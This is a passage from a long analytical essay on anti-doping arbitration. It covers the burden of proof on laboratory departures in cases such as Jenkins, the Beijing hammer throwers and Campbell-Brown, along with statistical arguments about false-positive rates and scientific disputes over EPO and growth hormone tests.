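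In the American Arbitration Association case *United States Anti-Doping Agency v. LaTasha Jenkins*, one analyst in Ghent extracted the steroids from the A sample and later did the chemical treatment that prepared the B sample's steroids for the instrument. In Cologne, two analysts divided the work on the A sample and swapped roles for the B sample. Both laboratory directors thought this was allowed because nobody had done the same step on both samples. The panel followed the Landaluce decision and held that an analyst who had handled one sample could not handle the other.

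Bowers, who testified for USADA, had helped draft the rule and admitted that the laboratories appeared to have broken it. But he could not see how this could have caused the finding. Even if an analyst in Ghent had added nandrolone to the sample, he said, Cologne would not have found it, because Cologne tested urine from a separate bottle. Cologne had also tested the A sample before Ghent tested the B sample. Jenkins's expert, David Black, described mistakes that the rule was meant to catch. For example, an analyst might confuse an athlete's sample with a control or put vials in the wrong slots of a machine, then repeat the mistake with the second sample.

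Jenkins had proved a departure, so USADA had to show that the departure had not undermined the validity of the finding. USADA argued that each laboratory's result confirmed the other's. The panel answered that "[t]wo wrongs do not make a right", because both laboratories had broken the rule and USADA could not use either result to support the other. The panel also said it had not found that the breach caused the results and had not decided whether Jenkins had used a banned substance. Doping.nl's *AAA 2007 No. 30 190 00199 07 USADA vs Latasha Jenkins* records that USADA had to pay all the arbitrators' fees and expenses.

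The panel was right that a second flawed test does not prove the first one sound, but it should have given some weight to the agreement between the two tests. Suppose sharing an analyst gives each laboratory a 1 per cent chance of reporting clean urine as positive. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that both laboratories make one is 1 in 10,000. The laboratories were in different countries and had different staff and instruments, so it is hard to think of a handling error that would have affected both.

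A better reason for the decision is that USADA did not call the analysts. Jenkins argued that USADA should at least have had them testify that nothing had gone wrong, but it relied on the laboratory directors, who testified by telephone. The panel also thought that laboratories should be held to their rules as strictly as athletes are to theirs. This idea had more influence in the next case.

### The Beijing hammer throwers

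Vadim Devyatovskiy and Ivan Tsikhan of Belarus won silver and bronze in the hammer throw at the 2008 Olympics. The Beijing laboratory then reported T/E ratios of about 8 in both men's A samples and isotope results that pointed to synthetic testosterone. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) disqualified them in December 2008. It also banned Devyatovskiy, who had already served a two-year doping ban, from all future Games. Both men appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld their appeals in *CAS 2009/A/1752 Vadim Devyatovskiy v. International Olympic Committee* (2010).

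The parties first disagreed about which version of the presumption applied. The Code was due to change on 1 January 2009, but the IOC had already put the new wording into its rules for Beijing. Under that wording, the athletes would have had to show that a departure could reasonably have caused the finding. The IOC argued that the new wording only clarified the old rule, but the panel called it a substantial change. The IOC's rules were also subject to the Code in force, which still had the old wording. The panel resolved this contradiction against the IOC because the IOC had written the rules. It therefore applied the 2003 text, and the athletes had to prove only a departure.

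#### Readings that did not match

The A and B samples contained the same urine, so the isotope test should have given about the same results for both. These are the gaps between each steroid and the reference steroid, pregnanediol, in parts per thousand:

| Steroid | Tsikhan, A | Tsikhan, B | Devyatovskiy, A | Devyatovskiy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testosterone | 6.16 | 6.80 | 4.63 | 5.07 |
| 5-beta-androstanediol | 3.34 | 4.19 | 3.71 | 3.38 |
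| Etiocholanolone | 2.61 | 1.80 | 0.62 | 2.24 |
| Androsterone | 2.93 | 1.76 | 0.19 | 2.02 |

The testosterone gap was above WADA's limit of 3 every time, but some other results changed a great deal between the two samples. The laboratory put the uncertainty of each reading at 1. If that is a 95 per cent range and the errors are independent, two readings of the same steroid should usually differ by no more than about 1.4. Before the reference steroid was subtracted, one of Tsikhan's five readings and three of Devyatovskiy's changed by more than that. Devyatovskiy's pregnanediol reading changed by 1.99, although synthetic testosterone does not affect that steroid.

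The laboratory's director, Moutian Wu, attributed this partly to the use of a different instrument for each sample. Paul Scott, the athletes' main expert, answered that a difference between instruments should move all the readings in the same direction by a similar amount. Schänzer, testifying for the IOC, suggested that steroids might behave differently in the furnace, but he had not brought the data and accepted that he could not clearly explain the variation.

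The panel had asked for a 253-page section of the laboratory's manual that might have dealt with these issues. The laboratory refused, citing confidentiality and competition. The panel held that the athletes should not be at a disadvantage in proving their case when the laboratory alone controlled the evidence. It found that the variation was a departure, even though neither the Standard nor the Technical Documents set a limit on variation.

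The IOC then had to show that the variation had not caused the findings. It succeeded for Tsikhan, whose testosterone gap was about twice the limit and fairly stable. It failed for Devyatovskiy, whose result Schänzer called borderline. Schänzer said he would have checked the athlete's earlier steroid profile before reaching a conclusion. The IOC tried to introduce the profiles on the second day of the hearing, but the panel refused because the IOC could have submitted them months earlier. The panel's reasoning is not entirely consistent, since an earlier passage seems to accept the B results of both men.

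#### The reconstructed record

The isotope instrument draws samples from vials in a numbered tray, and its software records which vial is in which position. Nobody can alter this record once a run has started. To change the order, an analyst has to stop the run and create a new record.

The Beijing analysts had interrupted the run for the A samples and moved vials by hand. In one case an analyst removed a reference standard from position 3, put an athlete's sample there for a single analysis, and then replaced it with another sample. The run also included urine from at least one other athlete. The laboratory later combined several records into one and put it in the documentation package without disclosing that it had combined them. In March 2009 the athletes' experts noticed that the combined record did not match the printed results, and the IOC did not explain why until July. The laboratory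 never supplied the original records. Wu said that staff had checked the vials when they unloaded them but had not recorded the check.

The panel called this an egregious departure. It accepted that it had no evidence of a mix-up. It reasoned that Tsikhan's results would have been completely inconsistent if the laboratory had lost control of the samples. Anthony Butch, the independent expert, agreed that moving vials created a risk but did not think the laboratory had lost control.

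#### The shared analyst

WADA had relaxed the different-analyst rule in 2008. An analyst who had worked on the A sample could now do most of the instrument work on the B sample, but could not handle the open sample. In Beijing, one analyst had run the instrument for the A sample's T/E test and then done the entire B test, including the chemistry.

The IOC argued that the rule was meant to stop an analyst from repeating a mistake with open samples, and that this analyst had not handled the open A sample. This is a good argument about the rule's purpose, but the text restricted anyone "involved in the analysis of the 'A' Sample". The panel applied the rule as written, although WADA had removed it from the Standard by the time of the hearing.

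#### Why both men won

The panel held that the reconstructed record and the shared analyst each justified annulling the results. This went further than the 2003 Code, under which a departure shifted the burden of proof but did not void the finding. The panel followed the Code on another fault, the laboratory's failure to document properly that a control sample known to contain steroids had not worked. It held that this departure was harmless because the laboratory could use reference standards instead.

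If the panel had asked the same question about the other two breaches, the IOC would have had a fairly strong answer in Tsikhan's case. The shared analyst had worked on the T/E test, whereas the panel was satisfied that the isotope results showed synthetic testosterone. A mix-up during the A run also would not explain a similar result from a separate bottle on another instrument. The decision is easier to defend in Devyatovskiy's case, because the IOC had failed to show that his isotope result was reliable.

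The panel reasoned that laboratories must comply strictly because athletes are held strictly liable, and it relied on Jenkins for this. Yves Fortier had sat on both panels, so the second decision is not entirely independent support for the first.

The arbitrators ordered the IOC to return the medals but said they were not exonerating the athletes. By then, the silver had gone to Krisztian Pars of Hungary and the bronze to Koji Murofushi of Japan, according to Fox Sports' *CAS reinstates Olympic medals for hammer throwers*. The IOC said it was disappointed and considering its options.

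### The 2009 wording

The IOC and the other organisations bound by the Code adopted the new version on 17 November 2007. It made one important change to Article 3.2.1:

| Stage | 2003 Code | 2009 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting presumption | The laboratory followed the Standard | The same |
| What the athlete must prove | A departure "occurred" | A departure occurred "which could reasonably have caused the Adverse Analytical Finding" |
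| What the organisation must then prove | The departure did not cause the finding | The same |

Under the 2003 text, Jenkins did not have to explain how sharing an analyst could have put nandrolone in her results. The 2009 text requires an athlete to offer such an explanation before the organisation has to prove anything. The change matters most when neither side has evidence about the cause, because the athlete used to win such cases and now loses them.

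The drafters' reasons for the 2009 change are uncertain. The parties to *CAS 2014/A/3487 Veronica Campbell-Brown v. Jamaica Athletics Administrative Association* (2014), a Court of Arbitration for Sport case, gave opposing accounts of them. The world athletics federation said the drafters had wanted to change the rule substantially. Campbell-Brown, a Jamaican sprinter, said they had only wanted to exclude trivial breaches that could not possibly affect a result, such as having too little liability insurance. The panel saw earlier drafts and comments from interested parties but found that they did not settle the matter.

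The Jenkins panel announced its decision on 12 December 2007, almost a month after the new Code was adopted, so that decision cannot have prompted the change. The Landaluce decision came a year earlier and is the kind of result that the new wording would prevent. It is reasonable to suspect a connection, but none of the awards identifies a case that the drafters had in mind.

WADA also dropped the different-analyst rule from the Standard at the start of 2009. The summary of the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2009/A/1931 E. & A. v. International Biathlon Union* (2009), a laboratory case about the blood-boosting hormone EPO, lists the end of this requirement among its main points. An athlete with the same facts as Jenkins could no longer prove even a departure from the Standard. Because the breach that had contributed most to laboratories' losses was removed at the same time as the Code's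 wording changed, it is harder to tell how much effect the new wording had by itself.

### How plausible the cause must be

The fullest discussion of the new test comes from Campbell-Brown's case, which concerned the collection of her sample. Nobody alleged that the laboratory had made a mistake. But the Code uses the same words about causation for breaches of the collection rules as for breaches of the laboratory rules, so the panel's explanation of them applies to laboratories too.

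Campbell-Brown won a 100-metre race in Kingston on 4 May 2013 and then could not produce the required 90 millilitres of urine. The officials should have sealed this partial sample in a special container and given her a new vessel for the next attempt. Instead they let her take the unsealed vessel to a waiting room with several other people in it. She put it on the floor while she fetched drinks from a cooler, and she ran her hands under a tap. Up to an hour later, she added more urine to the same vessel. The laboratory in Montreal later found hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic that doctors prescribe for high blood pressure.

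A majority of a Jamaican disciplinary panel found that she had committed a violation. The panel thought the breach could not reasonably have caused the result, because she had controlled the vessel throughout. It considered a reprimand sufficient, and she appealed.

The appeal panel complained that the word "reasonably" made little sense in a question about cause. The federation read the rule as requiring the athlete to prove it more likely than not that the departure could reasonably have caused the finding. The panel preferred a more lenient reading, under which the athlete has to establish facts from which a panel could rationally infer a possible link between the two. The link must be plausible and more than hypothetical, but it need not be likely. The panel thought this would exclude minor technical breaches while still protecting athletes, who can be found guilty without any intent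 to dope.

#### The evidence of contamination

Peter Sever, Campbell-Brown's expert, testified that people excrete the drug, that it survives normal water treatment, and that it is present in sweat. The vessel's lid had a spout, so a drop of contaminated water or sweat could have fallen in. He considered this "unlikely, but possible", and thought it more likely that she had swallowed the drug in contaminated food or drink, which would still have been a violation.

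Ayotte, who directed the Montreal laboratory, called contamination of the sample unrealistic. She said laboratories would often find the drug if it were so widespread in the environment, but in 2012 they reported it in only 101 of 194,393 samples worldwide, or about 0.05 per cent.

Over two months in 2013, however, 3 of 100 athletes tested at the Kingston stadium were positive for it. If the worldwide rate had applied, the chance of three or more positives would have been about 1 in 45,000. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, but the panel recognised that the cause could have been either contamination or deliberate use by several athletes in the same place. The panel gave more weight to the fact that at least two of the three positives came from partial samples that officials had handled improperly. The significance of this depends on how many of the 97 negative samples were also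 partial. If most were, two out of three would be unremarkable. Nobody knew, because the officials had not recorded partial samples, and the panel held that Campbell-Brown must not suffer for their failure.

All three arbitrators rejected sabotage. A majority held that they "cannot exclude the possibility" of accidental contamination, and that the burden had therefore shifted to the federation. That wording is weaker than the test the panel had just set, because a panel may be unable to exclude a merely hypothetical possibility, and the organisation should not have to exclude one at this stage. But Sever had described a specific route for the drug, and the majority also relied on the cluster of positives, so the result fits the stricter test reasonably well.

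The panel added that an organisation would face a substantially higher burden if it knowingly and persistently ignored a mandatory safeguard. Jamaican officials had admitted that they routinely ignored the rules on partial samples. The panel upheld Veronica Campbell-Brown's appeal and set aside both decisions against her (Court of Arbitration for Sport, *Veronica Campbell-Brown Cleared of Any Anti-Doping Rule Violation*, 2014).

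#### Where athletes fell short

The panel compared her case with others in which athletes had failed to show a plausible cause:

- An official left a sample at an athlete's home for 45 minutes, but it was in a sealed, tamper-proof kit.
- An athlete took an unsealed bottle to a media interview and covered it with a cloth. The arbitrator doubted that anyone had broken a rule, and relied on Ayotte's evidence that added EPO would have been obvious in the analysis.
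- An athlete complained that nobody had properly supervised his samples during a medal ceremony. The panel disbelieved him and called his theory "mere speculation".

The first of these predates the 2009 Code, but the panel thought the reasoning was consistent with the new test. In all three, the athlete alleged that something could have gone wrong but had no good evidence of how the substance could have got into the urine. Sever gave Campbell-Brown that evidence. An athlete challenging a laboratory under the 2009 wording will probably need a similar expert to explain how the particular breach could have produced the result. Under the 2003 wording, Landaluce needed only the laboratory's admission that it had broken the rule.

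### The old cases under the new text

No panel has reheard Jenkins's case or the charge based on Landis's T/E ratio under the 2009 wording, so the outcomes under it can only be estimated from the evidence in each case and the test in Campbell-Brown.

Jenkins would probably lose even if the different-analyst rule still existed. Black had described mistakes that an analyst could make, and a mix-up with a positive control could produce one false result. But Jenkins's finding came from two laboratories and two bottles. She would need a plausible account of how shared analysts in both Ghent and Cologne had made clean urine look positive. She offered none, and Bowers said in evidence that he could not imagine one.

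If a panel considered each laboratory separately, as hers did, she could still argue that a mix-up in Ghent might have caused Ghent's finding and that the breach in Cologne prevented USADA from relying on Cologne's. A panel that accepted this might shift the burden again. But the 2009 text concerns the cause of the finding, and it would be artificial to determine that cause without considering the second laboratory at all.

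Under the 2009 rule, Landis would probably still defeat the charge based on his T/E ratio. The laboratory had measured one ion where WADA required three, so it could have counted another compound as testosterone, as Goldberger's evidence suggested. The missing measurements were meant to prevent this error, which ties the breach directly to the result. The burden would then shift to USADA, which had no evidence to meet it.

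A stricter panel might disagree, because Goldberger did not identify such a compound in Landis's urine, and it would have had to account for most of the testosterone peak to raise the ratio from 4 to 11. His explanation might not be enough on the federation's reading in Campbell-Brown. But the panel's reading in that case does not require the explanation to be likely, and it seems unfair to require Landis to identify a compound that the laboratory could have detected only by making the measurements it omitted. Either way, he would still have lost the case as a whole because of the isotope result.

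The Beijing case would probably end differently for the two athletes. Devyatovskiy could show that an erratic isotope measurement might produce a borderline positive, and the IOC could not prove otherwise. Tsikhan could point to the vials that analysts had moved during the run, which might be enough to shift the burden, but the IOC could answer with the similar result from his B sample. The shared analyst would help neither man much, since the isotope test did not depend on that analyst's chemical work. Tsikhan would therefore probably lose his medal, unless a panel again held that the breaches voided the result regardless of their effect.

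### Breaches that void a result whatever their effect

Arbitrators have recognised an exception of this kind since before the first Code took effect. In case CAS 2002/A/385, an athlete had received no invitation to the opening of her B sample. The panel held that a procedural error could be serious enough to invalidate the entire test even if it was unlikely to have affected the result.

Two later panels applied the same principle. In the case of the Finnish biathlete Kaisa Varis (CAS 2008/A/1607), the arbitrators held that an athlete must have a reasonable chance to observe the opening and testing of the B sample, even where all the other evidence indicates doping. The Chinese judoka Tong Wen won on the same ground (CAS 2010/A/2161), after the 2009 wording had taken effect. The panel held that she had a right to attend the B sample analysis, regardless of who had requested it. Without a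 valid B result, the federation could not confirm the A result and so could not prove a violation.

The exception is hard to find in Article 3.2.1, which since 2009 has required a possible causal link. The Campbell-Brown panel explained it through the organisation's overall burden of proof, saying that some breaches make a test so unfair that a panel cannot be comfortably satisfied that the athlete doped. This is not quite convincing as a claim about evidence, because if all the other evidence points to doping, a panel may well be satisfied that the athlete doped and still think it wrong to punish them after such a test.

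The purpose of attending provides a better justification. Athletes or their representatives can check the seal on the B bottle and look for anything odd about the urine before anyone opens the bottle. A hearing cannot restore that chance once the laboratory has broken the seal. A causation test would make the right nearly worthless in practice, because athletes would find it almost impossible to prove that their absence had caused the finding when whatever they might have noticed is gone.

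The exception will let some athletes who doped escape punishment, and it could displace the 2009 rule if panels extended it to every important safeguard. The Beijing panel came close to doing this under the old text when it annulled results because of poor records and a shared analyst. The Campbell-Brown panel quoted that decision with approval, but the cases it cited for automatic invalidity all concerned attendance at the B sample. The panel did not decide whether the Jamaican officials' breach belonged in the same category, because Campbell-Brown had already won on causation.

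If panels confine the exception to safeguards that a hearing cannot replace, a shared analyst should not qualify, because the analyst can testify and another laboratory can often test the remaining urine. The case of the missing Beijing records is harder to decide. Without the original files, the athletes could not check which vial had produced which result, and only the laboratory that had altered the record could supply those files.

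## Scientists' criticism of the presumption and the evidence on laboratory error

The majority in the 2007 Landis hearing wondered whether the presumption was too lenient toward laboratories and left the question to others. Scientists took it up in August 2008, about five weeks after Landis lost his appeal. In *The science of doping*, a commentary in Nature, the biostatistician Donald Berry (2008) called the quantitative evidence against Landis "non-informative". He thought that laboratories and panels were reasoning wrongly from test results to guilt, so that cheats escaped and innocent athletes faced false accusations, but he did not argue that Landis was innocent.

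### Berry's objections

Berry's main complaint was that nobody had properly established how often the tests were wrong. A panel cannot tell how much weight a positive result deserves if it knows neither the false positive rate (the share of clean samples that a laboratory reports as positive) nor the sensitivity (the share of samples from doped athletes that it catches). Nature's editors agreed, writing in an editorial quoted in SportsFilter's *The Science of Doping* that without rigorous verification of the limits, the error rates "can never be known". That overstates the problem, because blind tests with clean samples could measure them.

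Berry also drew attention to repeated testing. Landis gave eight samples during the Tour, so a clean rider in his place would have had eight chances of a false positive. If each test had a false positive rate of 5 per cent (an assumed figure), the chance of at least one false positive would be 34 per cent. At an assumed 1 per cent, it would be about 8 per cent. This calculation treats the eight tests as independent. It also fits screening better than the isotope test, because the Paris laboratory originally ran the isotope test on only one of the eight samples. To be wrongly reported as positive, a clean rider would have needed both a high ratio and a wrong isotope result.

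The four metabolites illustrate his objection to choosing criteria after seeing the data. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of a false positive, independently of the others. An analyst who names one metabolite in advance will wrongly flag about 1 per cent of clean samples. An analyst who looks at all four and accepts any positive will wrongly flag about 3.9 per cent. Requiring two positives would cut the figure to about 0.06 per cent, though errors in the same urine sample are unlikely to be fully independent.

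This applies only partly to Landis, because WADA had set its limit of 3 and its one-metabolite criterion before he rode. But a criterion set in advance can still be too loose. According to *Nature's not into it* (2008), a post on the blog Trust but Verify, Nature's editors understood Berry to mean that anti-doping authorities had not adequately explained how they chose their criteria.

### The replies

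Nature printed three letters in response that September. Sottas, Saudan and colleagues (2008), in *Doping*, said in their title that "a paradigm shift" had taken place in testing. They had worked on T/E ratio limits based on an athlete's own earlier results instead of the whole population's.

Bowers, who worked for USADA, gave a longer answer in 2009. He accepted Berry's statistical reasoning but thought Berry knew too little about steroids. Berry had suggested that the body might naturally produce the metabolites of synthetic anabolic steroids, and Bowers said this was untrue. Bowers also thought Berry had underrated confirmation tests and findings based on several metabolites.

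He also disputed the claim about limits. Researchers had analysed 1,400 urine samples and arrived at a limit of 5 international units per litre for hCG, a hormone banned for men. Another 120 samples were all below that limit, but laboratories still started with a limit of 10 to be safe. In a study of 1,200 women, nobody exceeded the limit for 19-norandrosterone, the substance in the Jenkins case.

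These are good answers for some substances, but they help less in Landis's case because the body makes testosterone and his finding rested on one metabolite. Studies of this kind also measure how often people who haven't doped have unusual urine, which reveals little about how often a laboratory contaminates a tube or misreads a peak.

The argument continued in another journal, where Blackledge's *Bad Science* (2009) criticised the instrument data in the Landis case and Bowers's *Advocacy versus impartial scientific review* (2009) defended them. In *Floyd Landis*, Klaas Faber (2010) accepted the data for the sake of argument but still considered the conviction unsafe. He invited Bowers to provide a validated statement of, say, 99.9 per cent confidence that the finding had resulted from doping.

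Faber also complained that an athlete's experts could attack only the laboratory's procedure, not the science behind the test. That was not quite true in the Landis case, where the arbitrators heard Amory's evidence about testosterone, though it did little to help Landis.

No isotope measurement could support Faber's 99.9 per cent by itself, because the probability that a finding resulted from doping also depends on how common doping is.

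### How often a reported positive is false

Suppose laboratories analyse 100,000 samples. All the figures here are assumed. One sample in ten comes from an athlete who has doped, and the laboratories catch 10 per cent of these, because many athletes are tested after the drug has left their bodies. The false positive rate is 0.1 per cent. The laboratories therefore report 1,000 of the 10,000 doped samples and 90 of the 90,000 clean ones, so 90 of the 1,090 positives, or 8.3 per cent, are false.

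In general, if p is the share of samples from doped athletes, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate:

share of positives that are false = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + sp]

With sensitivity held at 10 per cent, the assumed rates give these results:

| False positive rate | Positives that are false, if 10% of samples are from doped athletes | Positives that are false, if 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 9.0% |
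| 0.1% | 8.3% | 49.7% |
| 1% | 47.4% | 90.8% |

A positive test is more likely to be false where doping is rarer, because more of the people tested are clean. In *Example*, a teaching example from the University of Dundee, 680 athletes test positive and only 190 of them are doping.

*The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (2025) reports that about 0.7 to 1.2 per cent of tests are positive and that most estimates of how many athletes dope are between 5 and 18 per cent. The average false positive rate therefore cannot be much above 1 per cent, or laboratories would report more positives than they do. An error rate of 5 per cent might be realistic for a screen but not for a reported finding.

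Below that ceiling, the number of positives is very little help in working out how many are false. Suppose laboratories test 100,000 samples and detect doping in 10 per cent of those from doped athletes. If 10 per cent of samples come from doped athletes and the false positive rate is 0.1 per cent, laboratories report 1,090 positives, of which 90 are false. If only 1 per cent come from doped athletes and the false positive rate is 1 per cent, the total is again 1,090, but 990 are false. Estimates of doping make the second case unlikely, but it cannot be ruled out from the number of positives alone.

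### What the B sample adds

In *"The science of doping" revisited*, Pitsch (2009) saw the requirement that both the A and B samples be positive as a strong argument that athletes who test positive are guilty. The strength of this argument depends on why an A analysis goes wrong.

With an assumed false positive rate of 1 per cent, the A analyses of the same 90,000 clean samples produce 900 false positives. If every athlete asks for the B analysis and the errors are all independent accidents, such as a splash from another tube, the B analysis repeats about one in a hundred of them, which leaves 9 false positives. All 900 remain if the errors all come from a flaw that both analyses share, such as a natural compound that the method misidentifies as a drug.

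The truth is probably somewhere between. If one error in ten comes from a shared flaw, those 90 survive, along with about 7 of the other 810 that happen to go wrong twice. Suppose also that the B analysis confirms all 1,000 true positives. The share of confirmed positives that are false is then:

- 0.9 per cent if all the errors are independent;
- 8.8 per cent if one in ten comes from a shared flaw;
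- 47.4 per cent if they all do.

A second laboratory using a different method, as in the Jenkins case, gives better protection because it is less likely to share the flaw.

### Measured error rates

Blinded experiments can show how often a test goes wrong, but Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, found that too few good ones were publicly available. They ran their own, giving 48 trained cyclists weekly injections of either EPO or a placebo for eight weeks. The accredited laboratory in Ghent, which took part in the study, knew the urine came from a research project but not which cyclists had received EPO.

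The laboratory's usual screening test flagged 7 of the 164 usable placebo samples (4.3 per cent) as suspicious. The researchers relabelled these, mixed them with seven other samples and sent them back. The laboratory repeated the test and got all 14 right, so none of the placebo samples would have led to a false report. The test caught 63.8 per cent of the samples from cyclists on EPO, but none of those taken 13 days or more after a dose.

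The evidence on shared flaws is encouraging, because the seven errors disappeared when the laboratory repeated the same method on the same urine. A second EPO test also gave nine false positives at the screening stage, but none in the samples that the first test got wrong, so the urine probably did not cause the errors. The researchers could not fully explain why the first test's results changed on repetition, but they suspected that the test was variable.

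However, even if the 164 samples are treated as independent, finding no false reports among them is compatible with a false-report rate of up to about 1.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Most disputes concern confirmed findings, but the laboratory repeated the test on only 14 samples, some of them from cyclists on EPO.

An earlier Danish study compared two accredited laboratories. According to Cyclingnews' *WADA lab defends EPO test*, one found EPO in every sample from the phase when volunteers were taking the most, and the other did not declare any sample positive. Schänzer, of the Cologne laboratory, replied that the second laboratory had only screened the samples and not used its accredited method. Either way, the study's worrying result was missed doping, which does not show how often clean athletes test positive.

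WADA probably holds the best data on laboratory error, from the test samples it sends to laboratories under its External Quality Assessment Scheme. The scheme is also meant to make laboratories' results more uniform, as Meija and Barroso (2023) explain in *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework*. However, Bowers wrote in 2009 that most of the urine in the scheme came from people who had taken a banned substance. Such samples can show how often laboratories miss a drug, but measuring false positives requires many clean samples.

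There seems to be no published false positive rate for accredited laboratories as a group, or for most individual tests. WADA's *2022 Anti-Doping Testing Figures* count the samples that laboratories analysed and the findings they reported, but readers cannot tell from these counts how many findings were wrong.

The fencer Paola Pliego missed the 2016 Olympics because the Mexican laboratory wrongly reported the stimulant modafinil, according to Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine*. WADA suspended the laboratory that November and mentioned only stricter quality checks, but the article takes the false positive to be the reason. The case shows that an accredited laboratory can report a drug that was not there, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar mistakes go unnoticed.

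### Requests for the data

Four Norwegian scientists spent several years trying to see the evidence behind the positive test of Erik Tysse, a Norwegian race walker banned in 2011 for CERA, a drug related to EPO. Two of them had been experts for Tysse. In *Doping and drug testing*, Boye, Skotland and colleagues (2017) wrote that the accredited laboratory in Rome had analysed the same urine three times with incompatible results and had given the Court of Arbitration for Sport manipulated images. They asked WADA and the world athletics federation for the original data and an uncensored laboratory report, and received neither.

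They also described a letter from the accredited laboratories to companies that advertised in Lab Times, the magazine that had printed their criticism. In the letter, the laboratories implied that they might stop buying equipment from companies that continued to advertise there.

Boye and colleagues' other main example was Steven Colvert, an Irish sprinter whom the Cologne laboratory reported for EPO. In one of its tests, proteins move through a gel and form bands, and synthetic EPO leaves a broad, faint area above the natural band. They thought the faint area in Colvert's sample looked much like those in samples from athletes the laboratory had cleared. They complained that the laboratory relied on its experts' experience, although the Court of Arbitration for Sport had ruled in 2001 that a result needs criteria that outsiders can check.

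Christiane Ayotte responded on the laboratories' behalf in the Sports Integrity Initiative's *EPO testing in anti-doping laboratories is no joke* (2016). The Cologne laboratory had tested Colvert's samples five times with two techniques, she wrote, and each result was consistent with synthetic EPO. The second technique, which separates proteins by electric charge, has numerical criteria. Colvert's three strongest bands were all in the synthetic region, with intensities of 61.8 to 100, while his strongest natural band measured 42.4. Experts at an Austrian laboratory had reviewed the data and agreed. She added that the critics could have bought the materials and tested their theory, but had never submitted any data.

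Ayotte's argument about the test result is stronger. Boye and colleagues wrote that the whole case rested on the faint area in the gel, but this ignores the numerical result. The Austrian review is weaker support than it sounds, though, because the reviewers worked from Cologne's data, so they could catch a misreading but not a mistake in preparing the urine.

Ayotte also conceded a possible mistake by a laboratory expert, who had reportedly testified at the hearing that Colvert's sample contained little synthetic EPO compared with natural EPO. She wrote that if the quotation was correct, the expert was wrong, because the bands overlap and the test cannot measure the proportions. A blog post, *WADA Labs Now Admit Mistakes Were Made in Steven Colvert Doping Conviction* (2016), replied that according to the transcript, both laboratory experts had made this claim. The error does not make the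 finding false, but the arbitrators had trusted those experts to interpret the gel.

The request for open data is reasonable whoever was right about Colvert, because the original image of an athlete's gel would let outsiders check for manipulation. Secrecy has some justification, since dopers study the tests too. Bowers quoted an email advising athletes to pay for research into what dose would clear their urine within 10 hours, but the image of one athlete's gel would be little help with that.

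Boye and colleagues also argued that the strong presumption of guilt after a positive test had removed the pressure on WADA to produce reliable results. They called this presumption strict liability, but that is a different rule, which makes an athlete's intent irrelevant. It would still apply if the anti-doping organisation had to prove every step of the laboratory's work. Their point about incentives applies better to the presumption of compliance, which gives a laboratory less reason to collect evidence of its own accuracy.

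In response to a later paper by Boye and the political scientist Roger Pielke, WADA said that scientific rigour matters greatly but that managing a doping case involves more than science, as Play the Game reported in *New study points to systemic shortfalls of scientific integrity in anti-doping*.

### Compliance and accuracy

Compliance with the Standard is evidence that a finding is correct only to the extent that following the Standard leads to correct findings. The Standard requires control samples and validated methods, among other things, so a laboratory that follows it should make fewer mistakes than one that does not. But if a standard set a limit that one in 200 clean athletes naturally exceeded, a laboratory that followed it perfectly would still report one in every 200 clean athletes it tested.

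The T/E ratio came close to this after WADA lowered the cut-off to 4. Faber quoted a survey in which 25 accredited laboratories reported 955 findings from 2005 with ratios between 4 and 6, of which further investigation had confirmed only 3. Some laboratories did not know the outcome of every case, but of 789 samples given the isotope test, only 2 contained synthetic testosterone or a related substance. Even if the laboratories had measured every ratio correctly and reported it as WADA required, the finding would have been almost worthless as evidence of doping.

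Faber went too far when he called such a ratio more a proof of being clean than anything else, because the isotope test can miss doping. His figures are less favourable to athletes at higher ratios. Between 10 and 15, a range that includes Landis's ratio of 11, laboratories confirmed 11 of 25.

Two laboratories can also follow the Standard and still reach different results. De Boer told The Analytical Scientist that some laboratories perform much better than the required minimum, which creates a regional bias. Nissen-Meyer, Skotland and Boye (2022), in *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?*, gave the example of Adam Seroczynski, a Polish canoeist who tested positive for clenbuterol at the 2008 Olympics. His urine contained less than 0.4 nanograms per millilitre, but WADA only required laboratories to be able to detect 2 nanograms per millilitre. A less sensitive laboratory could have reported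 him as negative without breaking any rule.

Clenbuterol, like most banned substances, has no decision limit. Researchers can still assess a test's error rates, contrary to what Nissen-Meyer and colleagues argued, because a laboratory has to decide whether each sample is positive. Researchers can give it clean samples and count the mistakes, as Heuberger and colleagues did for EPO. A positive like Seroczynski's, which he blamed on contaminated meat, is also not false in the usual sense, because the drug was in his sample.

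Two WADA-accredited laboratories disagreed about whether a urine sample from Benedikt Karus, a German amateur runner, contained EPO. The Cologne laboratory reported EPO after a gel test, while the Tokyo laboratory analysed the same sample by mass spectrometry and found none. Nissen-Meyer and colleagues believe that much of the EPO in the Cologne gel had leaked from neighbouring control samples, although Tokyo's method might have missed a very small amount. Karus received a four-year ban. A panel could presume that both laboratories had followed the Standard and still not know which result was right.

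## From the laboratory's conduct to the validity of the test, 2013 to 2026

An athlete can accept that the laboratory did everything WADA required and still argue that the test is invalid, or that WADA drew the line between positive and negative in the wrong place. The presumption of compliance covers only how the laboratory handled and analysed the sample, so it does not rebut this argument. Until 2015 the Code had no separate rule on who had to prove that a test was valid. The Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu won his case with such an argument in 2013, and WADA has since added a presumption that its tests are valid.

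### The growth hormone test

Veerpalu, a two-time Olympic champion in cross-country skiing, gave blood in Otepää, Estonia, on 29 January 2011. The accredited laboratory in Cologne reported synthetic growth hormone in both the A and B samples, and the International Ski Federation (FIS) banned him for three years. Its doping panel considered itself in no position to review a method that WADA had approved. Veerpalu appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which was willing to review the method and gave its decision in *Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* (2013).

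The pituitary gland releases growth hormone in about ten bursts a day, and the amount in the blood can vary 500-fold, so a high level is not evidence of doping. WADA's test instead compares forms of the hormone. The body makes a mixture of forms in fairly stable proportions, while the synthetic product contains only one, called the 22-kilodalton form after its mass. An injection therefore raises the ratio of this form to the others.

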